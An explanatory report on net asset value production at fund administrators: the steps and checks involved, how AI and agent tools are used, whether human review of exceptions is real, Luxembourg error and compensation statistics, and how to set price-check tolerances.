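# Human review of exceptions in AI-accelerated fund valuation: when it catches errors and when it becomes a formality

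## How a fund's value is calculated and where exceptions arise

An investment fund pools money from many investors and holds securities and cash on their behalf. Its net asset value (NAV) is what it owns minus what it owes. Funds usually state NAV per unit, because investors buy and redeem units at that price. A specialist firm called the fund administrator often keeps the fund's books and calculates the NAV.

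At the large administrators, software now gathers positions, cash balances and prices, compares them and runs a set of checks. People look only at the items that fail a check, called exceptions. A reviewer clears each exception by recording a decision to accept, correct or escalate it, and the administrator then releases (publishes) the fund's net asset value (NAV). This saves a lot of labour, but it protects investors only if the reviewer examines each exception closely enough that they might decide not to accept it.

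Researchers have rarely observed NAV reviewers directly. Public information about the process comes from a few academic papers and industry guides, and information about current systems comes mostly from what the firms that run or sell them choose to publish.

### The calculation

The formula is short:

NAV per unit = (assets − liabilities) ÷ units in issue

A fund with assets of €502m, liabilities of €2m and 25m units has net assets of €500m and a net asset value (NAV) of €20.00 per unit. An investor who puts in €10,000 receives 500 units.

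If one holding is overstated by €2.5m, the NAV per unit comes out at €20.10 instead of €20.00, and an investor who redeems 100,000 units receives €10,000 too much, at the remaining investors' expense. If the holding is understated, investors who leave that day receive too little and those who join pay too little. One cent on the unit price equals €250,000 of this fund's assets, so a €50,000 error may not change the rounded price. Regulators require correction and compensation only when an error exceeds a set size, called the materiality threshold.

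How often a fund calculates its net asset value (NAV) depends on its type. In the United States, mutual funds generally must do so at least once every business day, according to the regulator's investor guide *Net Asset Value*. Closed-end funds, which generally do not buy back their shares on demand, are exempt from that rule. Elsewhere, the interval ranges from a day to six months.

### Who takes part, and why the clock matters

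The manager decides what to buy and sell and sends the trades to the administrator. A custodian bank holds the securities and cash, and brokers may hold some of the cash too. According to IDC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Mutual Fund Share Pricing*, a guide from a US body for fund directors, price vendors collect prices from exchanges, brokers and other sources and send them to whoever keeps the books. Each regular delivery of data from a custodian, broker or vendor is called a feed.

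The audit happens much later, so it can find a wrong NAV but cannot prevent one. *A Tree-based Approach for Detecting Redundant Business Rules* (LeKhac, Markos and Kechadi, 2017), a University College Dublin paper written with an international investment bank, notes that Irish administrators are audited every year and keep evidence on file for the audit. It also states that a fund regulated in Ireland must have its NAV calculated and verified independently, and that the administrator is liable to its client under their agreement if the NAV is wrong.

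Before release, the main defence is the administrator's own review, which has to meet a same-day deadline. US mutual funds typically calculate their NAV after the main exchanges close at 4 p.m. in New York. *New Mutual Fund Quotation Service Deadline* (2009), a memorandum from the funds' trade association, ICI, records that Nasdaq's deadline for receiving the day's prices moved from 6:05 p.m. to 8:00 p.m. that November, the last of several extensions, while newspapers would still take their prices at 6:05. Sending prices to Nasdaq is voluntary, but IDC reports that the vast majority of funds do it. Funds therefore had between two and four hours to produce their prices.

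When data vendors began to value bonds as of 4 p.m. instead of 3 p.m., some fund companies worried that they would not have time to finish their valuations, according to an older trade report, WatersTechnology's *Funds Wary of Vendor Changes To Fixed-Income Pricing Times*.

Reviewers also have the least time per exception on days when a wrong price is hardest to tell from a real fall, because the deadline does not change when markets move and exceptions multiply. On 9 March 2020, the S&P 500 fell by nearly 8%. WatersTechnology's *Brown Brothers Harriman Re-Imagines AI Ecosystem After March Market Madness* recounts that the bank's staff had very little time to calculate their clients' NAVs while the number of price anomalies soared.

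Failures of the accounting system itself are rarer and more serious. In August 2015, a software upgrade corrupted BNY Mellon's US installation of InvestOne, the accounting platform it used to calculate NAVs. WatersTechnology's *BNY Mellon Coping After NAV Software Glitch Affects Dozens of Funds* cites a Financial Times count of at least 20 mutual funds and 26 families of exchange-traded funds affected.

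### The production steps

LeKhac and colleagues divide the work into six steps, followed by release. Their account of how much people did by hand is out of date, but the order of the steps is still a good guide. The figures in the examples below are invented to fit the €20.00 fund, except those taken from the paper.

The fund accountant starts with position reconciliation, recording everything the manager has bought and sold since the last NAV and comparing the resulting holdings with the custodian's statement. A difference between two records that should agree is called a break. Typically, the manager's trade file arrived late, so the custodian's feed shows 120,000 shares of a company while the books show 100,000. A timing difference like this tends to disappear the next day, while a break caused by a wrongly booked trade does not, though the two can look identical on screen.

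Next the accountant applies corporate actions: dividends, mergers, share splits and changes to a security's ISIN (its international identifying code). The custodian or a data vendor sends notice of these. Say the fund holds 100,000 shares at €50 and the company splits each share into two. The next price feed shows €25. If the notice has not been entered in the books, the holding's recorded value drops from €5m to €2.5m and the NAV from €20.00 to €19.90. A pricing check flags the 50% fall in price for the reviewer. The price is correct but the share count is wrong, so a reviewer who only confirms the price with the vendor will accept a wrong NAV.

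Pricing follows a ranked list. The prospectus, the legal document that governs the fund, fixes which sources the administrator may use, in which order, and what type of price to take. In the example that LeKhac and colleagues give, the fund takes the bid price from a vendor called Extel, then tries Telekurs if Extel has none, then Bloomberg. The price feeds produce several familiar exceptions:

- a price is missing at the preferred source and the system has fallen back to the next;
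- a price has not changed for days and may be stale;
- a price has moved by more than the tolerance, the size of movement above which a check raises an exception;
- two vendors disagree, where the fund takes prices from more than one.

Bond prices are harder to check because many bonds do not trade every day. The vendor supplies an evaluated price, which is an estimate, and the reviewer may have no closing trade to compare it with. If a fallback source supplies a mid-market price where the prospectus requires a bid, the value is wrong even though the number looks normal.

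The next step is to account for fees and accruals. LeKhac and colleagues give the example of an audit fee of €12,000 a year. A fund with a monthly NAV adds €1,000 to its liabilities each month or, if it has paid in advance, reduces its prepaid expense by the same amount. When the fund pays €1,000 of the bill, its cash and its accrued liability must both fall by that amount. In the practice they describe, the accounting system calculates the accrual and a person enters the payment. So the typical exception is a payment that appears on the bank statement but has not reduced the accrual, which means the expense is counted twice. An audit fee is too small to move the unit price of a €500m fund, but management and performance fees can move it. Because the administrator calculates those fees on the NAV, a mistake in an earlier step makes them wrong too.

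Cash reconciliation compares the books with the statement of every account the fund holds, and there may be many. The Dublin paper gives the example of a fund with a euro account at JPMorgan and a dollar margin account at Goldman Sachs. It notes that managers who once used a single broker came to spread their cash across several to limit their exposure to any one. Each extra account adds a feed with its own format and arrival time. A common exception is a dividend that appears as received in the books but not on the bank's statement. Either the money is late or the books have the wrong amount or date.

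Validation then tests the assembled result. According to LeKhac and colleagues, a fund has 50 to 100 business rules, one of which, labelled HLD01, fails if the cost of any holding is zero. Other checks test the total. One might raise an exception if the NAV has risen by 1.8% since the previous day while the fund's benchmark index has risen by 0.3%. That exception relies on the index vendor's feed and the administrator's own previous NAV, and it doesn't identify the cause, so the reviewer has to work back through the holdings. In 2017, LeKhac and colleagues described validation as purely manual and the most time-consuming part of the job. Accountants compared printed reports by eye and, where a difference exceeded the tolerance, attached evidence to a paper file. The firm's choice of rules and tolerances determines which exceptions its reviewers see.

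Once released, the NAV goes to the manager, to those who process investors' orders and to distributors such as Nasdaq. The exceptions left at this point are late or missing items, such as an approval that nobody has given or a file that has not arrived. BNY's *NAV Validation and Production Control*, a product page for funds that invest in other funds, lists late data and late approvals among the items its dashboards track against the cut-offs. The administrator of such a fund uses the released NAVs of the underlying funds as prices, so a NAV that contains an error looks like an official price.

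### What "AI-accelerated" covers

Firms use the phrase for three kinds of software that work differently and go wrong differently.

The oldest approach is fixed rules and matching. Software pairs each line of the custodian's statement with a line in the books, and tests values against conditions such as HLD01. The same input always gives the same output, and anyone can read the rule afterwards. BNY offers more than 200 standard validations, with tolerances the user can set, structured approvals and rules for clearing exceptions.

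Statistical and machine-learning models estimate what is normal for a given fund or security and flag or rank departures from it. In the late 2010s, Brown Brothers Harriman began to use supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from past cases that people have labelled, for its NAVs. The models replaced hundreds of hours of analysts' work sifting through thousands of pricing exceptions, according to WatersTechnology's *Brown Brothers Harriman To 'Transform' Its Fund Accounting Service by 2021*. WatersTechnology's *‘The end of the beginning’* names several tools the bank has built since: Ants weeds out false exceptions while staff strike the NAV, Linc handles reconciliations, and Guardrail checks NAV movements against a fund's history. The bank also sells NAVqc to managers who must oversee outside administrators. According to FTF News' *BBH Debuts NAV Solution*, the tool learns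 each fund's behaviour from its historical data and predicts how its NAV should move.

A model like Guardrail adds exceptions that a fixed tolerance would have missed, while a model like Ants removes false alarms, the exceptions that involve no error, before anyone reviews them. If a model like Ants mistakes a real error for a false alarm, even careful review cannot catch it, because the exception never reaches a reviewer.

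The newest tools are language-model agents, programs built on the kind of model behind ChatGPT that can carry out a series of steps, such as reading a document, drafting an explanation of a difference and proposing that a reviewer clear an exception. Sometimes they can also act. Arcesium's *Real Time Reconciliation Agent* is an unusually concrete account from a vendor. Fixed templates write the first email about a trade break. When the counterparty replies in ordinary language, a language model interprets the reply and determines the next step. If the fund agrees to match the counterparty's data, an agent can automatically amend the trade in the fund's books.

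### What administrators and vendors report in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented technology for the NAV itself is fixed rules with statistical models on top. BNY's *A scalable, innovative platform to support evolving accounting needs*, with figures as of October 2025, reports an output of more than 500,000 NAVs a month. Under AI-powered oversight, it lists comparing each fund's performance with others across the client base, detecting transactions with unexpected effects, and detecting odd movements in yield. It also claims "99.99% NAV accuracy" without defining it. If that means 99.99% of NAVs are correct, about 50 a month are wrong.

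Language-model agents are used more around the calculation than in it. Rob Stone runs automation at SS&C, a large administrator and software vendor. His *Choosing the Right AI Partner in Financial Services* (2026) counts 50 AI agents in production, up from just over 20, and lists classifying exceptions and sending them to the right team among the tasks that suit a language model. Stone excludes daily NAV calculation because it needs reproducible and auditable outputs, while a language model works by probabilities. SS&C sells the fixed systems he wants to keep using for that calculation, but his argument is sound.

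Other administrators describe related uses of AI. Northern Trust's chief executive writes that AI, including a proprietary platform called NT Byron, now handles document ingestion and reconciliation that once took countless hours by hand, but gives no error rates (O'Grady, *Message to Shareholders*, on the year 2025). Carta, which administers private funds, describes more automation. *Agentic cash reconciliation and SOI tagging for Fund Admin* (Pierce and Patel, 2026) presents agents that reconcile cash inside a monitoring system meant to "detect, resolve, and escalate issues" with as little user intervention as possible. "Resolve" there means that some breaks close with no person involved, but the announcement does not give the share. TMF Group, an administrator with offices in 87 jurisdictions, adopted an agent platform for fund operations in April 2026, according to its supplier DwellFi.

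Headcounts of "digital workers" are not very informative because firms are plainly not counting the same thing. BNY had more than 100 "digital employees" by October 2025, as Axios reported in *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). Each can be a bundle of agents with its own login and email address, and the number covers the whole bank. ITnation, a Luxembourg trade publication, reports that some of the largest administrators use up to 100 for repetitive document work. Stone reports 3,500 digital workers at SS&C, separately from the 50 AI agents.

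In these accounts, agents prepare the material a reviewer uses to decide, and in cash reconciliation they sometimes make the first decision. None of the accounts describes an agent releasing a daily NAV alone.

The claims about time saved come from sellers. Juniper Square (2026) announced an agent called Fay that runs more than 150 checks on an administrator's output and, the company says, cuts the time for reviewing financial statements by about 80%. Fay's customers are finance chiefs at private-market fund managers, who review statements periodically, so the figure does not apply to a nightly NAV. Fay's design matches Stone's division of work, in which a model reads the documents and ordinary code does every calculation.

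### The second pair of eyes

Administrators have traditionally checked the NAV with a maker-checker control, in which one person does the work and another approves it. *7 AI plays for streamlined and profitable fund administration*, from the consulting and accounting firm Grant Thornton, applies this idea to automated production. AI gathers and validates positions, cash and several price feeds, and administrators review the exceptions before release. Michal Kazio, a manager at the firm, says the automation "pauses at critical points" so that people can review and approve before it continues. He also asks for dual sign-off and an audit trail. His colleague Karl Rohloff adds that staff need to know why the software flagged an item.

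The advice is sensible, though the firm giving it also sells help in following it, and it doesn't resolve the problem of how much the reviewer knows. A human maker used to handle the positions and prices before the checker saw them, so at least one person knew in some detail what had happened in the fund that day. When software is the maker, the reviewer sees each exception without that background, perhaps with a drafted explanation attached. Two sign-offs then add less assurance than they appear to, because both people depend on the same gathered data. The measures that Grant Thornton proposes for this kind of automation include NAV accuracy, hours saved, complete audit logs and the rate at which staff clear exceptions, but a reviewer could score very well on the clearance rate by approving everything unread.

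Part of the industry regards the pause for human review as temporary. WatersTechnology's *OnCorps Eyes AI-Driven Fund Administration*, an article about a Boston vendor of AI agents, says that keeping a human in the loop is the currently accepted model at most risk-averse institutions. It reports that the expected next step is to let agents complete the process without a person in specific use cases.

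## How often published values are wrong, what errors cost and who answers for them

Luxembourg funds, which held about €6,200bn at the end of 2025, must report significant NAV errors to the national regulator, the Commission de Surveillance du Secteur Financier (CSSF). In its annual report for 2025, the CSSF counts 239 NAV calculation errors, compared with 234 in 2024 and 344 in 2023.

Most of the declarations funds made in 2025 (1,393 of 2,218) concerned breaches of investment rules, such as holding too much of one issuer's securities or straying from the policy in the prospectus. A fund can break an investment rule and still publish a correct NAV. The CSSF's totals combine these breaches with NAV errors, so the two are easy to confuse. Its total for 2023 was 1,609 declarations, almost five times the number that concerned NAV errors.

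| Declarations to the CSSF | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAV calculation errors | 344 | 234 | 239 |
| Breaches of investment rules | 1,265 | 1,297 | 1,393 |
| Other errors | not counted | not counted | 586 |
| Total | 1,609 | 1,531 | 2,218 |

The total rose by 45% in 2025, mainly because the rules changed. On 1 January 2025, Circular 24/856 replaced a text from 2002 and added a category for "other errors". In that category, 416 cases concerned costs or fees that were not paid in line with the fund's rules. Another 79 concerned the cut-off, the deadline for an order to get a given day's price. In 53 cases an investment was allocated wrongly, and in 38 the fund misapplied swing pricing, which adjusts the unit price so that investors who trade in large amounts bear the dealing costs they cause.

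Fee payments led to more declarations than the NAV calculation did. The comparison is not quite fair, because the circular's definitions cover only significant NAV errors but set no such condition for other errors. Still, a reviewer who approves fee exceptions without proper checks because the amounts are small is doing so in the area where Luxembourg funds declared the most administrative mistakes.

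### When an error is large enough to count

When it announced the reform, the CSSF (2024) highlighted the separate thresholds for different types of fund. Each is a percentage of the NAV, and a fund must both correct and report any error that reaches the threshold, according to the law firm Arendt's summary, *New CSSF Circular on NAV errors, non-compliance with investment rules*. The circular's term for this materiality threshold is "tolerance threshold", which is unrelated to the tolerance a firm sets for its own automated price checks.

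Arendt gives thresholds of 0.20% for money market funds (down from 0.25% under the old circular), 0.50% for bond funds (unchanged) and 1% for equity funds. Alternative funds, which mostly serve professional investors, have more freedom. According to *What CSSF circular means for fund managers*, a page from the fund administrator Aztec Group, the fund's management body sets the threshold, which can be as high as 5%. It must base its choice on a documented analysis of factors including the fund's risk profile, its valuation procedure and whether investors can redeem. It must also tell investors if it chooses a higher threshold.

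Suppose the fund from the earlier examples, with net assets of €500m and 25m units at €20.00, has a holding worth €10m, or 2% of the fund. A bad price overstates the holding by 40%, so the books show it at €14m. The NAV is then €504m and the unit price €20.16, both overstated by 0.8%. In general, the percentage error in the NAV equals the holding's weight multiplied by the percentage error in its price, here 2% × 40%.

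| Type of Luxembourg fund | Threshold | Is a 0.8% error significant? | Overpricing of a 2% holding that reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money market | 0.20% | Yes | 10% |
| Bond | 0.50% | Yes | 25% |
| Equity | 1% | No | 50% |
| Alternative, at the maximum | 5% | No | 250% |

This calculation requires the holding's weight at the correct price. If a reviewer takes the 2% from a report that already contains the wrong price, the true overstatement is about 0.57%, which is still significant in a bond fund, but only just.

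A reviewer could make the same mistake in two funds, and it would appear in the regulator's figures for only one of them. A firm that judges its review by the number of errors it has to declare will tend to rate the review of its equity funds above that of its bond funds, even if its reviewers are equally careless with both.

Thresholds in the United Kingdom and the United States depend less on the type of fund. British regulatory guidance has long treated an error below 0.5% of the unit price as ordinarily too small to require compensation. American rules set no percentage, but by industry convention a fund acts on errors of at least one cent a share and reworks individual investors' transactions once the error reaches 0.5% of the NAV. The 0.8% error, worth 16 cents on a €20 unit, would lead to compensation under either approach, even in an equity fund.

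### What correction involves

When an error is significant, the fund has to do more than correct the NAV. Circular 24/856 (CSSF, 2024) also covers working out the financial impact, paying compensation and notifying the regulator, as well as who bears the cost of putting things right.

In the example, suppose investors redeem 250,000 units and buy 100,000 at the wrong price of €20.16. Redeeming investors take €40,000 too much out of the fund, and new investors pay €16,000 too much. In a bond fund, both the new investors and the fund have a claim to compensation. In an equity fund, the circular does not require anyone to pay, so the new investors and the fund bear the losses.

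Investors owed small amounts may not be compensated, even when the error is significant. Mondaq's *FAQ on CSSF Circular 24/856* describes a "de minimis" amount below which funds don't have to compensate investors, and which they can apply without asking the CSSF first. The manager's internal policy should provide for this threshold and its level. If the CSSF asks, the manager has to show that the threshold matches the bank fees for transferring the money.

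Since 2025, a fund of the types sold to the public has needed a special audit report on an error if total compensation exceeds €50,000 or a single investor is due more than €5,000, twice the previous limits. In the example, an investor who had put more than €630,000 into the bond fund that day would be due more than €5,000, so one institutional order would be enough to require a report. The declarations made in 2025 required 105 special reports, 29 of them under the old limits, and those made in 2024 required 107. These figures cover all kinds of declaration, including breaches of investment rules. Auditors check a sample of the remaining errors as part of their annual work on the fund.

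### What the counts leave out

None of this gives an error rate, because the CSSF does not publish the number of NAVs that Luxembourg funds calculate. It does report that they had 13,319 fund units, or separate portfolios, at the end of 2025. If each had calculated a NAV on 250 days, there would have been 3.3 million NAVs in the year and one declared error for every 14,000. At one NAV a month each, there would have been 160,000 and one declared error for every 670. The true rate is probably nearer the first figure, since most of these portfolios belong to ordinary retail funds, many of which deal daily. But the twentyfold range is too wide to be much use to anyone benchmarking their own error rate.

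The numerator is also a problem, because one declared error may cover many wrong NAVs. A missed share split, for example, can distort every NAV until somebody notices it.

Errors below the thresholds can also be large in money terms. Based on the totals in the CSSF's *Newsletter No 296* (2025), Luxembourg's retail bond funds averaged about €490m per portfolio in mid-2025, its equity funds €520m and its money market funds €4bn. At those sizes, a bond portfolio could be misvalued by nearly €2.5m, an equity portfolio by nearly €5.2m and a money market portfolio by nearly €8m without the error counting as significant. These amounts are errors in the fund's value, and investors lose money only to the extent that units are bought or sold at the wrong price.

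These figures also cannot be used to test BNY's claim of "99.99% NAV accuracy". At about 50 wrong NAVs a month, BNY alone would exceed Luxembourg's 239 declared errors within five months, but it may count errors of any size or count each affected NAV separately.

The count also excludes errors that nobody found. While reviewing funds' year-end documents in 2025, the CSSF identified NAV errors and investment breaches that the management bodies, managers and service providers of several funds had all missed. It does not give the number. These errors had presumably passed every check before release, including any human review by the administrator, and then gone unnoticed for some time.

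The most serious limitation of these statistics for judging reviewers is that they leave out errors caught before release. They cover only the large errors that reviewers missed and somebody noticed later. Calculating a detection rate (the share of real errors put before reviewers that they find) would also require the number they caught, which the CSSF does not collect in these declarations. A rise in declared errors could therefore equally mean that reviewers had become careless or that someone had got better at finding old mistakes. The 2025 figures are also harder to interpret because 190 of the declarations received that year fell under the old circular, which covers errors detected before 2025.

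The report on 2025 does not break down NAV errors by cause. It comes closest in its discussion of investment breaches. Of 573 breaches of investment policy, 210 related to the EU's rules on sustainability disclosure. The CSSF attributes these to failures of internal control (procedures, data, IT or communication), human errors such as poor portfolio decisions, and purchases of assets that did not meet the fund's commitments, but does not say how many cases each accounts for. The official figures therefore do not show whether stale prices, missed corporate actions or careless clearing cause the most NAV errors. Nor do they show whether automation contributed to the drop from 344 errors in 2023 to 234 in 2024, or to the lack of further improvement in 2025, when the threshold for money market funds became stricter.

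### What errors cost

The compensation figures are more informative, though those for 2025 are provisional because some cases are still open. Payments "to funds" go to the fund itself, for the benefit of all its unitholders.

| Compensation, €m | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAV errors, to investors | 49.6 | 11.8 | 5.8 |
| NAV errors, to funds | 14.1 | 8.6 | 6.7 |
| Investment breaches, to investors | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
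| Investment breaches, to funds | 7.4 | 4.1 | 9.9 |
| Other errors, to investors | not counted | not counted | 2.1 |
| Other errors, to funds | not counted | not counted | 9.1 |

NAV errors affect individual investors more directly than investment breaches do, because identifiable people buy or sell at the wrong price. There were more than five times as many breaches as NAV errors in 2025, but compensation for breaches went almost entirely to the funds.

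Compensation for NAV errors came to €63.7m in 2023, €20.4m in 2024 and €12.5m so far for 2025, or about €185,000, €87,000 and €52,000 per declared error. These averages are rough, since payments and declarations may not match exactly. They varied far more than the number of errors did, which suggests that a few large cases make up most of the money in a bad year. This is a guess, because the CSSF doesn't publish the individual amounts. If this is right, a reviewer's record over one quiet year is weak evidence of what the next missed exception will cost.

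The CSSF points out that total compensation remains small relative to the assets that funds manage. The €12.5m total is about €2 for every €1m of assets. But most of those assets belong to people who did not trade at a wrong price, and the losses fall on a much smaller group. The total also leaves out errors below the threshold, errors that nobody found and the staff time that corrections take.

### Who answers when software did the work

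Circular 24/856 makes three groups responsible for ensuring that errors are treated properly: the fund's *dirigeants* (its directors or equivalent), the investment fund manager, and "those involved in the functioning and control" of the fund. It has separate sections on the roles of the directors, the manager, the administrator and the depositary (the bank that safeguards the assets). These duties apply to people and firms whatever tools they use, so an administrator that lets an AI agent reconcile cash keeps its responsibilities.

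The practical question for directors is whether the fund has any procedure for handling errors. Funds now report in their annual self-assessment questionnaire to the CSSF whether they have a formal policy for this, according to *Further legal and regulatory developments*, a summary by the law firm AKD.

The manager answers for how the fund values its assets. Another law firm summary, Elvinger Hoss Prussen's *Luxembourg IFMs valuation framework*, sets out what the CSSF expects of a manager's written valuation policies. They should require a formal review of all material valuation questions before a new fund launches, and again before it invests in a new type of asset. They should also include checks that the manager values investments, especially illiquid ones, often enough for the fund's NAV schedule. The review before investing in a new type of asset matters a great deal when exception checks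 are automated, because a model that has learned what is normal from a fund's past has little relevant data on assets the fund has never held.

The administrator calculates the NAV. LeKhac and colleagues noted that administrators of Irish funds are contractually liable to their clients if the NAV is wrong. But managers remain responsible for the work they delegate. Of the administrative sanctions that the CSSF imposed on managers between 2020 and 2025, 56% involved poor supervision of delegated activities and 47% involved weak governance and internal control. The percentages overlap because many cases involved more than one failing. Supervision of delegates was also the largest category of findings in the CSSF's 2025 inspections of managers, at 18%.

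The CSSF found weaknesses in how eight managers checked that outside portfolio managers got the best available terms on trades. They relied on periodic questionnaires, which the portfolio managers answered in general terms, without figures, defined limits or independent verification. Some managers had no documentary evidence of their checks. These findings concern trading rather than valuation, but the same could easily happen with NAVs. A manager who receives a monthly statement that the administrator "reviewed and cleared all exceptions" cannot tell from it whether anyone examined them.

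Since 17 January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required fund managers to manage the risks of relying on outside IT providers, including through contracts and continuing monitoring. The CSSF held workshops on the new requirements with selected managers in 2025 and intends to include more managers in 2026. A manager or administrator may be able to recover money from a software supplier, depending on the contract, but this does not give the fund's investors another party to hold responsible. A reviewer's firm would also struggle to defend wrongly clearing an exception by saying the software recommended it.

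### Whether any rule requires the review to be real

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act seems to fit this problem exactly. It requires that people be able to oversee an AI system effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, named in the article as automation bias.

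The human oversight duty in Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. In finance, the Act's list covers assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. It does not include fund accounting, so the duty almost certainly does not apply to NAV production. Much of the software used there follows fixed rules and might not count as AI under the Act anyway. A firm could still reasonably use Article 14 as a checklist, but it sets no minimum for how many errors the overseer should find.

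Financial supervisors have asked for human oversight in general terms. In the preface to the CSSF's *Annual report 2023* (2024), its director general, Claude Marx, wrote that firms adopting AI must ensure "proper governance, human oversight and explainability", but he did not explain what human oversight would have to include. He also cautioned against further AI rules for finance while supervisors did not fully know how firms were using the technology.

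Valuation remains a key priority in the CSSF's plans for 2026. The regulator intends to inspect how managers organise it and to monitor whether firms apply Circular 24/856 correctly (CSSF, 2026). Its annual report adds a study of how a sample of managers handle delegation and the risks of relying on third parties. The fund priorities listed there do not include human review of AI, but an inspector could ask about it as part of valuation or delegation, since a manager who can't explain how people check an automated NAV can hardly claim to supervise it.

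The CSSF made 59 on-site inspections of fund managers in 2025 but only two of fund administrators, so an administrator may wait a long time for one. For most administrators, the first outsider to test whether a sign-off reflects a real review will probably be a client or an auditor.

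## Setting the automated checks that decide what reviewers see

Reviewers never see a wrong price that passes every automated check, so a firm determines much of the quality of its review in advance, when it chooses the checks and sets their tolerances.

Regulators leave most decisions about setting these checks to the firm. *COLL 6.3 Valuation and pricing*, guidance from the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, contains a fairly full list of pricing controls. Fund managers should reconcile holdings, cash and units in issue to the source records, accrue interest and expenses at every valuation, and regularly review prices that did not come from the main source. They should set "reasonable tolerances" for movements in the key elements of a valuation and investigate anything outside them. The FCA gives no figures for these tolerances, and it allows a manager to run a control less often if any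 effect on the unit price would be immaterial.

### What each check finds and what it misses

The simplest check compares today's price with yesterday's. It finds errors that make a price jump, such as a misplaced decimal point, a price in pence where the books use pounds, or a share split that nobody has booked. But it measures only change, so once a reviewer has accepted a wrong price, that price becomes the baseline. The next day the same wrong price passes, and the correct price raises an exception when it arrives. A price that goes wrong a little every day may never raise one. If a bond's recorded price rises 1% a day while its true value stays the same, the books overstate it by more than 10% after ten trading days, though no daily change comes near a 5% tolerance.

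A price that has stopped moving also passes, because its daily change is zero. Funds need a separate check for stale prices, and some regulators require one. An Irish rule for retail funds, reproduced by Better Regulation, requires both movement thresholds and a procedure to query prices that show little or no movement over time. The law firm Matheson's *Central Bank Of Ireland Consults On Changes To UCITS Rules* (2025) reports that the Central Bank has since proposed to repeal and replace its regulations for these funds, so the current text is worth checking before relying on the rule.

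A stale-price check can miss old prices if it tests only whether quotes are still arriving. *In the Matter of ICE Data Pricing & Reference Data, LLC* (2020), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, against a large price vendor, describes a check with this flaw. The vendor produced its own estimates for most of the 2.8 million bonds and similar securities it priced, but for about 46,000 of them it passed on a quote from a single broker or other market participant. Its system alerted staff when a provider had sent no quote for more than 20 business days. Until April 2019, it did not alert them when a provider kept sending the same quote, because the clock restarted whenever a quote arrived. For 48 mortgage securities, clients received unchanged prices for more than 18 months. The vendor paid $8 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

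The number of unchanged days that should raise an exception depends on the asset. FundCount, a software vendor, advises firms to define "stale" separately for each asset class. A large company's share price deserves a look if it stays the same to the cent for two days, while a private loan may get a new valuation only once a quarter. The check also works better on the price in its original currency, because a stale dollar price still changes every day once the system converts it to euros.

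Comparing vendors' prices catches errors that only one vendor makes. *Know your responsibilities when using third-party pricing services*, advice from the accounting firm CohnReznick, recommends checking the main vendor's prices against a second vendor or independent broker quotes, and challenging the main vendor when the difference exceeds a tolerance. For derivatives, the counterparty's valuation can serve the same purpose.

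This check of one vendor's price against another's fails when the vendors share a source. The vendor in the SEC case did not tell clients which broker had supplied a quote. If a second vendor had relayed the same broker's quote, the two prices would have matched exactly, and the check would have passed a price that rested on one broker's opinion. Two independent estimates of a bond that rarely trades will normally differ a little, so exact agreement is a reason to ask both vendors where they got the price.

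Matching positions and cash between the administrator's and custodian's records finds missing trades, wrong quantities and dividends that have not arrived. It cannot find a mistake that both records contain, such as a trade that the manager reported wrongly to both. The check should compare individual lines rather than totals, because a missing receipt of €1m and a missing payment of €1m cancel out in a total.

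The FCA includes units in issue, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the €500m fund from the earlier examples receives €5m for 250,000 new units, and the accountant records the cash but forgets the units. The NAV per unit is then €20.20 instead of €20.00, although every price, holding and bank balance is correct.

Accrual checks recalculate what the fund should have set aside and compare the result with the books. Suppose the manager's fee is 0.75% a year, or about €10,300 a day on €500m, and somebody has typed 0.57% into the system. The shortfall is about €2,500 a day, which is far too small for a movement check to catch, and it is nearly the same every day. After a year it comes to €900,000, or 3.6 cents a unit. The check has to take the rate from the contract, because a recalculation that uses the rate in the system will repeat the mistake.

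The last main check compares the movement of the whole NAV with a benchmark. It can catch any kind of error, including one that nobody thought to write a rule for, but only if the error is large enough to move the whole NAV. It is also not much help with stale prices. If the bond market falls by 1% and the prices of 30% of a bond fund's holdings have frozen, the NAV falls by 0.7%, and the gap of 0.3 percentage points passes the check. Two errors in opposite directions can also offset each other and go undetected.

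*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026) recommends classifying errors by the trace they leave in the data, because the trace determines which check can find them. The paper deals with scientific data that software extracts from published papers, but the advice suits a NAV desk equally well. Before adding a check, a firm should be able to name an error that the new check would find and the existing ones would miss.

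### Fixed, volatility-adjusted and NAV-impact tolerances

A fixed tolerance applies the same percentage limit to every price in a class. A volatility-adjusted tolerance compares today's move with the security's usual daily move, for example the median size of its moves over the past 90 days. A NAV-impact tolerance multiplies the price move by the holding's weight in the fund and flags the price if the result exceeds a set limit. The table applies all three to invented holdings in the €500m fund. The NAV-impact limit of 0.05% equals €250,000, or one cent a unit.

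| Holding | Weight | Usual daily move | Today's move | Fixed, 5% | Volatility-adjusted, 4 times usual | NAV impact, 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bond | 2% | 0.2% | +3% | Passes | Flagged (15 times) | Flagged (0.06%) |
| Small biotech share | 0.25% | 4% | −6% | Flagged | Passes (1.5 times) | Passes (0.015%) |
| Large-company share | 3% | 1.2% | +4% | Passes | Passes (3.3 times) | Flagged (0.12%) |
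| Corporate bond with a frozen price | 1% | 0.3% | 0% | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The fixed tolerance does worst here. It flags a volatile share on an ordinary day and passes a government bond that has moved 15 times as much as usual. However, everyone understands it, and an auditor can check it with a calculator.

Adjusting for volatility deals with both of those cases, but the result depends on the price history. If a price stays unchanged on more than half of the days, its median daily move is zero, and even the smallest change looks extraordinary. Past errors and sharp swings in the history make the tolerance too wide. The adjustment also doesn't help much when the whole market moves. On a day like 9 March 2020, when the market fell, many correctly priced shares move far more than usual. On such days it is better to measure each share's move relative to its market. This also exposes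 frozen prices, because a share that has not moved at all then stands out.

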